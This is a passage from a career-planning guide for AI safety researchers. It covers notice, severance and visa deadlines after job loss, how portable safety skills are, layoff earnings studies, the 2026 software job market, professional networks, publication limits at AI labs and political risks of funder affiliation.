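| Notice, UK | One week after a month's service, rising to 12 weeks | Depends on the contract | Usually just the end date |
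| Severance, US | No federal right, but many companies pay it | Rare | Rare |
| Severance, UK | Redundancy pay after two years | Rare | Rare |
| Unemployment benefit, US | Usually, after a layoff | Usually none | Usually none |
| Unemployment benefit, UK | Yes, with enough National Insurance contributions | Usually means-tested only | Usually means-tested only |
| Health cover, US | Can usually pay to stay on the employer's plan | Buys their own | Buys their own |
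| Health cover, UK | National Health Service (NHS) | NHS | NHS |

US employers usually don't have to give notice before dismissing staff. The main exception is a federal law that requires employers with 100 or more staff to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. The law doesn't apply when a company closes a team of ten.

Statutory redundancy pay in the UK may also be smaller than people expect, because the law caps the weekly pay used to calculate it. A 30-year-old with three years' service gets a little over £2,000, however high their salary was. For an engineer, this legal minimum matters much less than what their employer chooses to pay.

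In the US, unemployment benefit can make savings last considerably longer. California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, has long capped it at $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks. That comes to $11,700, so a person who spends $4,000 a month and has saved $24,000 could last almost nine months instead of six. Someone who resigns usually can't claim unless they had good cause, and a finding of misconduct can disqualify someone who was fired. The state decides whether there was misconduct, so it is still worth applying if an employer alleges it.

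In the UK, unemployment benefit based on past contributions is less than £100 a week and lasts for up to six months. People with more than £16,000 in savings can't get Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, until they have spent their savings down to that limit.

Health cover is the biggest difference between the two countries. Under a US law known as COBRA, people who leave an employer with 20 or more staff can usually keep its health plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the whole premium plus a 2% fee. At the average premium in the 2025 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, this would be about $800 a month for one person and $2,300 for a family. A plan from the public insurance marketplace may be cheaper, and people have 60 days to enrol after losing employer cover. Either premium adds to the monthly spending that a US reader's reserve has to cover.

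Contractors and grantees can make up for some of this by asking for more money. A contractor might ask for 30 days' paid notice, and a grantee can budget for health insurance and a month or two of job searching. An organisation can also receive the grant and employ the researcher. It will charge a fee, but the researcher may then qualify for unemployment benefit.

### How long a sponsored worker can stay

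For someone on a work visa, the limit on how long they can stay in the country after leaving a job may matter more than the money. US Citizenship and Immigration Services says that workers in the main sponsored categories, including H-1B and O-1, can generally stay for up to 60 days after their job ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner. The period usually starts the day after the last day they were paid for. They can't work during it without separate permission, and the agency can shorten it.

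Within that time, the worker needs to leave the country, apply to change to another status or find a new sponsor. An H-1B worker can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer has properly filed a petition, without waiting for approval. Because the employer needs time to prepare the petition, the worker may need an offer within about six weeks.

Recent graduates working on a student visa can be unemployed for a total of 90 days during the usual year of post-study work, or 150 days if they get the extension for science and technology graduates. Earlier days without a job count towards the total, so a graduate who took two months to find a first job has already used most of the 90.

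In the UK, an employer has to tell the Home Office when it stops sponsoring a Skilled Worker. The Home Office then normally writes to the worker and gives them 60 days to leave or make a new application, or less if the visa is about to expire. The 60 days run from the Home Office's decision, which may come some weeks after the job ends, but relying on that delay is risky. A new employer must sponsor the worker, who has to apply again before starting the job.

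Savings don't extend any of these deadlines. Someone with $24,000 may be able to afford a six-month job search but be allowed to stay in the country for only two months of it. In the US, an extra month on the payroll may be more useful than the same money as a lump sum, because the 60-day grace period usually runs from the last paid day. An immigration lawyer should confirm this before anyone relies on it, particularly if the employer has told the person to stop working while still on the payroll.

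The best protection is an immigration status that does not depend on one employer. The UK's Global Talent visa lets holders change jobs or work for themselves, and US permanent residents can do the same. Both can take a lot of time and money to get, so it makes sense to start while a job seems secure. Governments change these rules often, so anyone who gets notice should check the official guidance the same day.

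### Leave with a right to return

University professors can often try a risky job without giving up a safe one, because many universities let them take unpaid leave for a year or two. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on safety at OpenAI for two years from 2022. In May 2024, near the end of his time there, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, but he had a professorship to go back to.

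A secondment similarly lets someone work for another organisation for a fixed period while remaining an employee of their own, which often keeps paying them and recovers the cost from the host. This suits government AI work, where an agency may need an expert for only a year.

In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows assignments between federal agencies and universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits. Assignments can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. Someone joining a federal agency this way can stay on their home employer's payroll, and the two organisations agree how to split the cost. A professor going to CAISI, which has lost two directors this year, would be much safer on an assignment than resigning to take a government job. Employees of AI companies can't use the scheme because private companies don't qualify.

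A right to return is of little use if the job no longer exists. A postdoc whose contract ends in a year gains little from two years' leave, and a nonprofit that loses its main grant may have no post left to offer. A promise of "a similar role" can also turn out to mean the same salary but quite different work. The written agreement should therefore name the post, the pay and the latest date for returning. It should also cover what happens if the assignment ends early, which either side can choose under the federal scheme. Sponsored workers also need to check that going on leave won't break the terms of their visa.

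Even when leave works out, a professor may miss a promotion round or lose doctoral students, and colleagues have to cover the teaching. For most people with a permanent post, these drawbacks are small compared with those of resigning, so leave is worth requesting even if the employer has no formal policy.

### What to ask before signing

People have the most bargaining power after an employer makes an offer and before they accept it. A junior candidate may not be able to change a standard contract, but the answers still help in comparing offers and deciding how much to save. These are the points most worth getting in writing:

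- When do the first shares vest, and does a person who loses their job in a layoff get a proportional part of them?
- Can the company cancel or buy back vested shares, and can former staff sell on the same terms as current staff?
- How long does someone have to use their options after leaving?
- How much notice and severance does the company give, and does it require a promise not to criticise it in return?
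- Does severance apply if the company closes the team and offers different work? OpenAI's reported break-up of Preparedness is the kind of case where this would matter.
- Does the employee have to repay a signing bonus or moving costs if they leave within a year or two, and does that include being dismissed?
- What can the employee share with outside evaluators, and who can approve it?
- On what date does health cover stop? Some plans run to the end of the month, and others end on the last day of work.
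- Will the employer keep a sponsored worker on the payroll during notice, and will it support an application for permanent residence?

If severance or equity worth several months' pay depends on the wording of a contract, an hour with an employment lawyer is cheap by comparison. Anyone who later has to sign an exit agreement should ask for time to read it and get advice, even if the company says the terms are standard.

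## Building skills that employers outside the field pay for

Savings and good contract terms help a person through the first months after a job ends. The length of the job search and the pay in the next job depend largely on whether other employers want the skills the person learned in the last one.

### General, specific and task-based skills

Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which raises productivity more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere. A machinist who trained in the army can work for a steel company, but much of what a fighter pilot learns has little civilian use. In AI safety, learning to run experiments on hundreds of chips at once is mostly general training, while learning one company's internal tools and approval process is mostly specific.

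Becker also worked out who pays for the training. If it is general, rival firms will bid for the trained worker, so the firm that did the training can't profit from it and won't pay for it. The worker pays by accepting a lower wage while learning:

**wage during training = MP − (1 − a) × C**

Here MP is what the worker could produce without the training, C is what the training costs, and a is the share of the later benefit that the employer keeps. Suppose a worker could produce $8,000 a month and the training costs $2,000 a month. If the training is fully general, a is zero and the wage is $6,000. If it is specific and the worker and employer split the benefit equally, a is one half and the wage is $7,000.

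Workers who are laid off lose what they invested in firm-specific skills, because no other employer will pay for those skills. The firm loses its investment too, so Becker expected firms to be slower to lay off workers with such skills. This offers some protection against routine cuts, but none when a funder withdraws and the organisation closes.

Becker's theory assumes profit-seeking firms in competitive markets, and he noted that the US military behaved differently. It paid for much of its pilots' training and then lost many of them to better-paid civilian jobs. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots had done much of their training in the armed forces. Donors to AI safety fellowships similarly pay for technical training that fellows can take to any employer, so a fellow gets general skills more cheaply than the trainee in Becker's theory does.

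Most skills are useful in some other jobs but not all. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) argued that skills carry over to jobs with similar tasks. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps more of their skills than one who becomes a baker. In the simplest version of their model, analytical tasks have a weight between 0 and 1 in each occupation, and manual tasks have the rest. The share of skills a worker keeps is 1 minus the difference between the two occupations' analytical weights, so someone who moves from a weight of 0.75 to one of 0.5 keeps 75%.

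Gathmann and Schönberg used surveys of German employees to measure how much occupations differ in their tasks, then followed the careers of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. They calculated that if a graduate were displaced after ten years in an occupation, pay would fall by 12.3% after a move to an occupation with similar tasks and by 30.1% after a move to one with very different tasks.

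Many safety staff have spent far less than ten years in their role. In the model, each year of experience in an occupation and its tasks raises pay by a constant percentage, so someone with three years could lose about 3.7% of their pay by moving to a similar job and 9% by moving to a distant one. On a salary of $120,000, those losses are about $4,400 and $10,800 a year.

### What a layoff does to later pay

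*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), the classic study of pay after layoffs, found much bigger losses. It used quarterly pay records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers. It compared people who had worked for one firm since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, and so had at least six years' service, with long-serving employees who kept their jobs. It also adjusted for fixed differences between individuals.

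Pay records don't show whether someone quit or lost their job, so Jacobson and colleagues looked separately at firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak, where most departures were probably involuntary. Six years after leaving these firms, workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25% of their earlier pay. Their pay had started to slip three years before they left, and it recovered little after the third year. People who left healthier firms lost about half as much at first and caught up within three to five years.

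Losses also depended heavily on the type of new job. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing lost 38%, while those who found another manufacturing job lost 18% to 20%. This fits the idea that skills carry over to similar work, but the loss for those who stayed in manufacturing is still large. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that these workers had lost something tied to their old employer, but could not tell what it was.

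A researcher with two years at a nonprofit would probably lose less than 25%. They have had less time to build up skills or seniority that only one employer rewards, and the 25% figure comes from Pennsylvania during a severe recession. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010) found smaller losses in Connecticut, over 30% at first but no more than 15% after six years. For someone in their twenties, the main harm may be missing a few years of pay rises. The comparison between firms is more relevant to AI safety, because if a large funder withdrew, its grantees would be more like workers in a mass layoff than people leaving a job in the ordinary way.

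### How portable each kind of safety work is

A role is more likely to be portable if safety organisations fill it from outside the field. They can usually hire an accountant or a lawyer who knows little about AI, and that person could presumably return to work outside the field just as easily. But they tend to want someone from inside the field to run a fellowship programme.

The ratings below are judgements based on the tasks in each role.

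| Safety work | Outside jobs with similar tasks | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation: testing what AI systems can do and how they behave | Software testing, data science, checking models at banks and insurers | High for people who build the tests, medium for those who mainly write the questions |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Machine learning engineering, applied research | Medium |
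| Training and engineering | Machine learning, cloud and general software engineering | High |
| Security | Cybersecurity in companies and government | High, though US demand has fallen |
| Operations | Finance, human resources, legal work, programme management | High for specialists, medium for people who run field-specific programmes |
| Policy | Regulation, compliance, government relations, consulting | Medium, and mostly within one country |
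| Conceptual research: theory and argument about how advanced AI might behave | University posts in philosophy, mathematics or theoretical computer science | Low |

Two people with the same job title can have skills that differ a lot in value to employers outside the field. One evaluator may write software that runs thousands of tests and flags faulty results, which many companies need. Another may write expert questions about dangerous pathogens, which few employers outside AI safety and biosecurity would pay for. Interpretability researchers write much the same code as machine learning engineers but may never have built anything that customers use. Building a tool that other teams depend on would help make up for that.

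Demand for security staff outside the field has long been strong, but the evidence for 2026 is mixed. Curry (2026) reported a steep drop in the period to September in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*. Yet cybersecurity was among the leading areas of technology hiring worldwide in the second quarter, according to Free Press Journal's *AI, GenAI, Big Data & Cybersecurity Drive Global Tech Hiring*. Both can be true if the US market is large but shrinking. Security staff also have more choice within AI safety than most, because nearly half the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board list their skills.

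Operations staff do work that every organisation needs. In his May interview with Qureshi, Todd listed management, accounting, hiring and finding offices among the skills that safety organisations are short of, and said that people from almost any field might have them. Relying on other nonprofits as the fallback is risky. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers, recorded 22,487 nonprofit cuts from January to November. That was 22% fewer than in the same months of 2025, but nearly four times the total for all of 2024. An operations manager is safer with a CV that a company would also understand, one that gives budgets and team sizes instead of using the field's jargon.

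People who manage research or evaluation projects might consider product management, which involves deciding what a team should build and keeping the work on track. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) found that product managers were doing well while demand for engineers had stalled.

Policy staff can often move to another subject more easily than to another country. Someone who knows how Congress handles AI could work on data protection in Washington, but much of that knowledge would be of little use in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance.

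Conceptual researchers have the fewest job options. Few companies would have hired Demski to continue the same research after MIRI closed its theory team. These researchers can keep one applied project going, such as testing a theoretical claim on a real model, so that they have recent code to show employers.

Location affects portability too. Gathmann and Schönberg concluded that displaced workers lose more where similar jobs are scarce. Rachitsky reports that technology jobs are concentrating in the San Francisco Bay Area and that remote work is at a record low. An engineer in a small city may still have to move to use skills that hundreds of employers want.

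### Testing a role against real vacancies

A person can check in an afternoon how well their current work qualifies them for jobs outside AI safety. They find three current vacancies outside the field that they would accept and could plausibly get, preferably with different kinds of employer, and list what each one requires. Next to each requirement, they write down evidence from their present role that a stranger could check, such as a tool, a report or a manager who would confirm the work. Confidential work counts only if their current employer will let them describe it.

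Here is the result for an imaginary evaluator at a nonprofit:

| Requirement | Bank, model testing | Health company, data science | Software company, machine learning | Evidence from present role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code that other people use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test software that two other teams run |
| Experiment design and statistics | Yes | Yes | | Public evaluation report |
| Explaining results to non-specialists | Yes | Yes | | Briefing for officials |
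| Working with large databases | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cloud systems | | Yes | Yes | None |
| Keeping a live service running | | | Yes | None |
| Rules on financial models | Yes | | | None |

The evaluator has evidence for three of the bank's five requirements, three of the health company's five, and only one of the software company's four. All three employers want database experience, so that is the gap to fill first. The evaluator could fill it at work by moving the team's test results into a proper database, which would probably help the team too. Learning the rules on financial models would take up evenings and help with only one of the three jobs.

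We can estimate how much time this is worth. Suppose better evidence would cut the gap between jobs from six months to four. For someone with a 25% chance of losing their job each year and net spending of $4,000 a month, that saves an average of $2,000 a year. Suppose it would also get them a similar job instead of a distant one, and the $6,400 difference in yearly pay calculated above lasted five years. That adds $8,000, bringing the total to $10,000 a year, or a little over four weeks' pay on a $120,000 salary.

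These assumptions are generous, so most people should probably spend at most a few weeks a year on skills their job doesn't need. Skills they can learn by doing their job slightly differently take much less extra time.

### Whether software is still a safe fallback

Many technical people in AI safety assume they could always go back to ordinary software work, as rmoehn did in 2020. The 2026 figures support that assumption for experienced engineers much more than for beginners.

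Technology companies announced 178,450 US job cuts from January to November, according to Blumenfeld. That was more than any other industry and 16% more than in the same months of 2025, even though cuts across the economy fell by 41%. The count covers all of those companies' employees, including many who don't write software. But James (2026) reported in *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* that in May the industry led in hiring plans as well as announced cuts.

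Vacancies for software developers have partly recovered. CFi.CN's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the job site Indeed, reported in July that US software postings had risen nearly 15% since February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. But software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and most of the past year's postings were for senior roles.

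It is hard to tell how many of the layoffs AI caused. Employers gave it as the reason for 142,393 cuts through November, 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They may exaggerate, since investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* mentioned that objection in the spring, but still called it plausible that over 20% of Bay Area software engineers would be laid off this year. The figures since then look milder, with California employers announcing 21% fewer cuts across all occupations through November than a year earlier.

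Young workers have been hit hardest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from a fixed set of US firms with several million employees to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do few. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

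Software developers follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures, updated monthly, show a large fall in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest groups and growth for older ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the fall among young developers at 20%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

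For someone who needs a fallback, how the decline happened matters more than why. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. A young developer who already has a job may therefore be fairly secure, but one whose fellowship has just ended is looking for the kind of job that firms have cut back on.

Todd is more optimistic about automation. He argued to Qureshi that partial automation often raises pay, and the same argument applies to the number of jobs, at least at first. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that is good at this might make them 20% or 30% more productive. The number of radiologists has grown, and he put their average US pay at around $500,000. He also gave the example of a marketer who isn't worth hiring because they would cost $50,000 and bring in $30,000. If AI raises that revenue to $60,000, the company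 has a reason to create the job.

Whether this happens depends on how much more work customers want. If each radiologist can handle 25% more scans, hospitals need 20% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. They will employ more only if scans grow by over 25%. Demand for software could well grow that fast as software becomes cheaper to write. The recovery in postings is consistent with this, but Rachitsky's finding that demand for engineers has stalled suggests the recovery may not last.

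Todd's argument and the payroll data are compatible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Beginners tend to get small, well-defined tasks that somebody else can check, and AI can now do many of these alone. Todd's radiologists are highly trained and have many other duties, so they are a better guide to a research manager's prospects than to a recent fellow's.

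He advised starting with the skills that pay well now and leaning towards the parts that are harder for AI, such as managing people and dealing with messy problems. He expects people will have to move to other skills as those become valuable. A junior researcher could follow this advice by taking charge of a whole system, including handling complaints when it breaks, instead of only writing code to someone else's plan. Until they have that experience, they should probably save enough for a nine-month job search instead of a six-month one.

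### The pull towards building more capable AI

One objection to building marketable skills is that some of the employers who most want them are the companies developing the most powerful AI. Someone who protects their income by getting better at training large models also becomes more attractive to those companies. If they lose their safety job and need income, they may take a job making AI more capable, which many people in the field think increases the danger. Thinking about the next job can also influence which projects people choose in their current one, because a project that makes a model more useful may look better on a CV than one that shows where it fails.

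The risk of advancing frontier AI capabilities applies mainly to skills in model training and engineering. An evaluator can move to a bank, or a security engineer to a hospital, without making frontier AI more capable. Refusing to learn how to train models would also harm safety research, because many proposed safety methods have to be tested during training.

People often reply that if one person turns down a job building more capable AI, somebody else will take it. This argument is fairly convincing for junior jobs with hundreds of applicants, but weaker for the few people with long experience training large models, who are harder to replace and whom companies most want to hire.

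The skills that pay best during a boom may be a poorer hedge than they look. Hombert and Matray (2021), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, studied skilled French workers who started their careers during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Those who joined the technology sector earned 5% more at first than similar workers elsewhere, but 6% less after fifteen years. Job losses and weak demand after the boom did not explain the difference. In a later version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray (2026) attributed the difference to skills going out of date faster. Today's methods for training models could date just as quickly, but statistics, careful testing and managing people probably won't.

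People who are short of money may still be tempted by jobs they would rather refuse. It helps to decide while still employed which jobs to refuse, and to save enough to refuse them. Someone who spends $4,000 a month would need $12,000 to search three months longer for an acceptable job. Anyone who would turn down work on more capable AI will overestimate their fallbacks if they count those vacancies in the three-job test.

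## Keeping professional ties in mainstream machine learning and policy

An evaluator with the right skills for a bank's model-testing job still has to hear about the vacancy and convince a stranger that their past work was good. Contacts outside AI safety can help with both, which may shorten the gap between jobs.

Contacts outside AI safety are also less likely to all lose their jobs at the same time. Suppose someone has four contacts who could recommend them, each with a 25% chance of losing their own job this year. If the four work for unrelated employers, the chance that all of them lose their jobs is about 0.4%. If one donor pays all four salaries and the only danger is that the donor withdraws, the chance is 25%. Since a few donors fund much of AI safety, someone who knows only people in the field could find their whole network applying for the same jobs.

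A reference from the head of a small alignment nonprofit may be enough for another safety group, but a hospital's hiring manager may never have heard of the nonprofit or its head. A reference from a former professor or a collaborator at a well-known company will probably carry more weight with that manager.

### What the LinkedIn experiments found

Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that people often find work through weak ties, meaning acquaintances outside their close circle. MIT News explains that acquaintances' networks overlap less with a person's own than close friends' networks do, so acquaintances can pass on information the person would otherwise miss. Wang and Uzzi (2022) write that nobody had properly tested whether weak ties cause people to find jobs. Comparing people with different networks can mislead, because job hunters add more contacts and sociable people may do better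 anyway.

Karthik Rajkumar, a social scientist at LinkedIn, and four co-authors got around this problem in a study published in *Science* in 2022. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn ran experiments that randomly varied the new connections it suggested to more than 20 million members. Some members saw more people with whom they shared many connections, and others saw more people with whom they shared few.

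The 2015 experiments covered over 4 million members, who made 19 million new connections. Rajkumar and his co-authors counted a job move when a member joined a company where their contact had started at least a year earlier and the two had been connected for at least a year. They measured the strength of a tie by the number of mutual connections and how often the two people messaged each other.

Measured by mutual connections, moderately weak ties helped most. A new contact was more likely to lead to a job move as the number of mutual connections rose to about ten, and less likely beyond that. Measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most and the strongest helped least. Simple correlations in the same data made close contacts look more useful. One likely reason is that close colleagues often follow similar careers whether or not they help each other.

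The 2019 experiments covered more than 16 million members and about 2 billion new connections, but were too recent to show later job moves. They showed that weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, where many technical safety staff would look for fallback jobs.

Even the most useful kind of new connection led to a job move less than 0.5% of the time. If the chance were 0.3%, a hundred such connections would give a person a 26% chance of at least one move. A suggested contact on a website is a very thin relationship, though, and someone who has worked with a person for a month can presumably do more for them. The study supports the idea that weak ties produce job moves, but it did not measure how long anyone was out of work, so it doesn't show how many months those ties save.

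Two safety researchers in Berkeley might easily have fifty contacts in common. A former classmate at an insurance company who shares five contacts with one of them is closer to the range that helped most, although the limit of ten shared contacts is approximate.

### How closed the field is

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which people share funders, friends, housemates and places to publish. (Transformer is an AI news site whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) METR, for example, began as a project of another safety nonprofit. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners.

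Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even professional alignment researchers generally have to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong and win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum.

This closeness saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he can message someone he knows but has to vet a stranger. Contacts inside the field are therefore the better route to another safety job. rmoehn, the programmer who ran out of grant money, thought knowing too few people had counted against him. Contacts outside the field supplement these and matter most when safety employers stop hiring.

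David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at mainstream machine learning venues. Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) drew a long argument on LessWrong, and Transformer lists the three reasons he heard most:

- Everyone they want to talk to already works with them.
- They don't know how to write machine learning papers.
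- They are too busy, and nobody wants to do it.

The first may be true while a person has a job, but it stops being true when their colleagues lose funding. The second is a skill gap that gets harder to fix after a layoff. Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own account, that not publishing protects researchers from competition because anyone interested in their work has to ask them about it, but an employer outside the field won't know to ask.

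Several readers of Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One pointed out that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest. Another said that training organisations now recruit well beyond the field's original community. Mainstream researchers have also moved towards safety. *You should go to ML conferences* counted about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML, another leading conference, as relevant to safety or alignment. Safety researchers can therefore meet many people outside the field without changing subject.

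### Publications as evidence for an outside employer

Outside employers can judge a person's work only if it is public and in a form they recognise. The times below are rough guesses and assume the research is already finished.

| | Extra work | What it shows an employer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | A few hours to two days | How the person reasons and writes | Few employers outside the field know the forums |
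| Preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) | An hour if it already looks like a paper, one to three weeks if not | Methods, results and knowledge of earlier work | No independent expert has approved it |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Another week or two, plus a wait of three months or more | Reviewers judged it good enough for a known venue | Slow, and the quality of reviewing varies |
| Open-source code | Two days to two weeks, then some maintenance | Whether the person can build something others can run | Less about whether they choose good problems |

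A software company will probably care most about the code, and a university about the reviewed paper. A bank may want some of each. A forum post works best as a plain-language explanation of the project, with links to the paper and code.

Researchers can share a result right away and submit the same paper to a conference, so that review delays only the official approval. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. That delay matters if people have to wait for the result, but most machine learning researchers post a preprint first. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

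The review delay still matters to job hunters, because a fellow on a five-month programme who submits a paper at the end of month four won't have a decision until about two months after the programme ends. The preprint and code should therefore be online by the last day of the programme.

Writing the paper also takes time away from research, and commenters on *Publish or perish* disagreed about whether that is worthwhile. One thought that, for some people and projects, aiming for a conference would cut useful work by half or more and could push them towards worse questions. Another, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that review forces clearer thinking and exposes work that duplicates published research. He also thought that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without a record outsiders can read. The first commenter could more easily do without such a record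 because he had a PhD and was already in touch with many neuroscientists.

For someone with no publications, one peer-reviewed paper is probably worth the effort. A tenth adds much less, so by then a preprint is usually enough.

### When an employer controls what staff can publish

People at AI companies may do excellent work that is never published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's publication review involved an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would come across. This affected which projects people took on, he said, because few want to spend months on a paper that may never be released.

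Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report of tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers. Work that might expose weaknesses in a product was among the hardest to publish. Some papers were never released, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

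Suppose a researcher finishes a first project eight months into a job, and the company holds the paper for six months. If the job ends after a year, the paper is still two months from release, and the researcher no longer has a colleague's access to the people who decide whether to publish it. If the company has blocked publication of a second project, that work may appear on the researcher's CV as a single vague line.

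Well-known researchers can cope with limits on publishing. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google, partly because of friction over publishing, according to Willison (2025). Nolan cites figures from the data company Zeki that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. People at those companies often know who did what, so an unpublished project is less of a handicap there than it is for a junior researcher applying to a health company.

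Before accepting a job, a candidate can ask how many of the team's projects in the past year led to a public paper, and how long approval took. After joining, an employee benefits from having at least one project with a university collaborator, who can later vouch for the work. The employee can also ask the company to approve a short public description of each project as it finishes, since this is easier to get approved than a whole paper. Reviewing papers for a conference maintains outside contacts without revealing anything confidential.

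Government staff can face the same problem. CAISI, for example, has stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that in August, Congress began asking why.

### Policy contacts and the risk of affiliation

Policy workers depend less on papers than on contacts who will take their calls after an election. If all their contacts belong to one party, they can lose their job and their network at once when the government changes. Career civil servants are useful contacts whoever wins, because they usually stay on. So are committee staff from both parties and people in agencies that deal with related subjects such as cybersecurity or export controls. Knowing only the head of an agency is risky because that person may not hold the post for long, as when Collin Burns was in charge of CAISI for only a few days.

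In the US, a connection to one funder or company can count against someone years later. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is about two officials, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan. Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, before taking senior White House posts in 2021. He brought Buchanan in from CSET on an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed the university.

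The Examiner then reported that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding at the time. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. Senator Ted Cruz had already argued in 2024 that staff hired this way might be shaping policy for their funders' benefit.

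Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the scheme to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that the men's ties to CSET did not mean its donors were telling them what to do, since donors often support people who already agree with them. But a junior official may still have to explain a donor's investments, despite having no control over them.

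The criticism became much broader in September 2026, when Trump officials began attacking effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026) cites a 2024 survey in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* in which 70% of the movement leaned left, which makes the movement an easy target for Republicans.

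Anthropic's connections have drawn similar attention. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported an effort to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of AI "doomerism". A week earlier, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) had tied organisations that warn about AI to the company's allies. A grant could therefore attract suspicion to someone who had never worked for Anthropic.

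Moving towards the Trump administration or the AI industry does not avoid the problem. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors links between government and business, criticises people from both parties. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argued that such hiring helps companies get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) profiled Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI plan, who now works at OpenAI.

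It is hard to say how often people lose or miss out on jobs because of any of this. Matheny now runs the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, and Buchanan had taken leave from a professorship. Junior staff have less to fall back on. A person with well-known ties to effective altruism would presumably struggle to get a political post at the Pentagon today, but the same ties might be harmless in London, or in Washington under another president.

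A policy researcher is better off disclosing who pays them than hiding the affiliation. The Examiner got its documents through a freedom of information request, and a connection looks worse if someone has concealed it. It also helps to build a record that doesn't depend on that funder, for example by writing a paper with someone from the other party's think tank or taking on a project with different funding. Published work that disagrees with a funder is especially good evidence of independence.

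### What the upkeep costs

No one appears to have studied how much outside contacts help people who lose jobs in AI safety. There are no published figures for how many found their next job that way, how much time it saved them, or how employers outside the field judge a forum post. Fellowship programmes could find out fairly easily by asking their alumni. Until they do, a person can only work out how much the contacts would have to help to be worth the time.

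These are guesses at a year's upkeep for a technical researcher:

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
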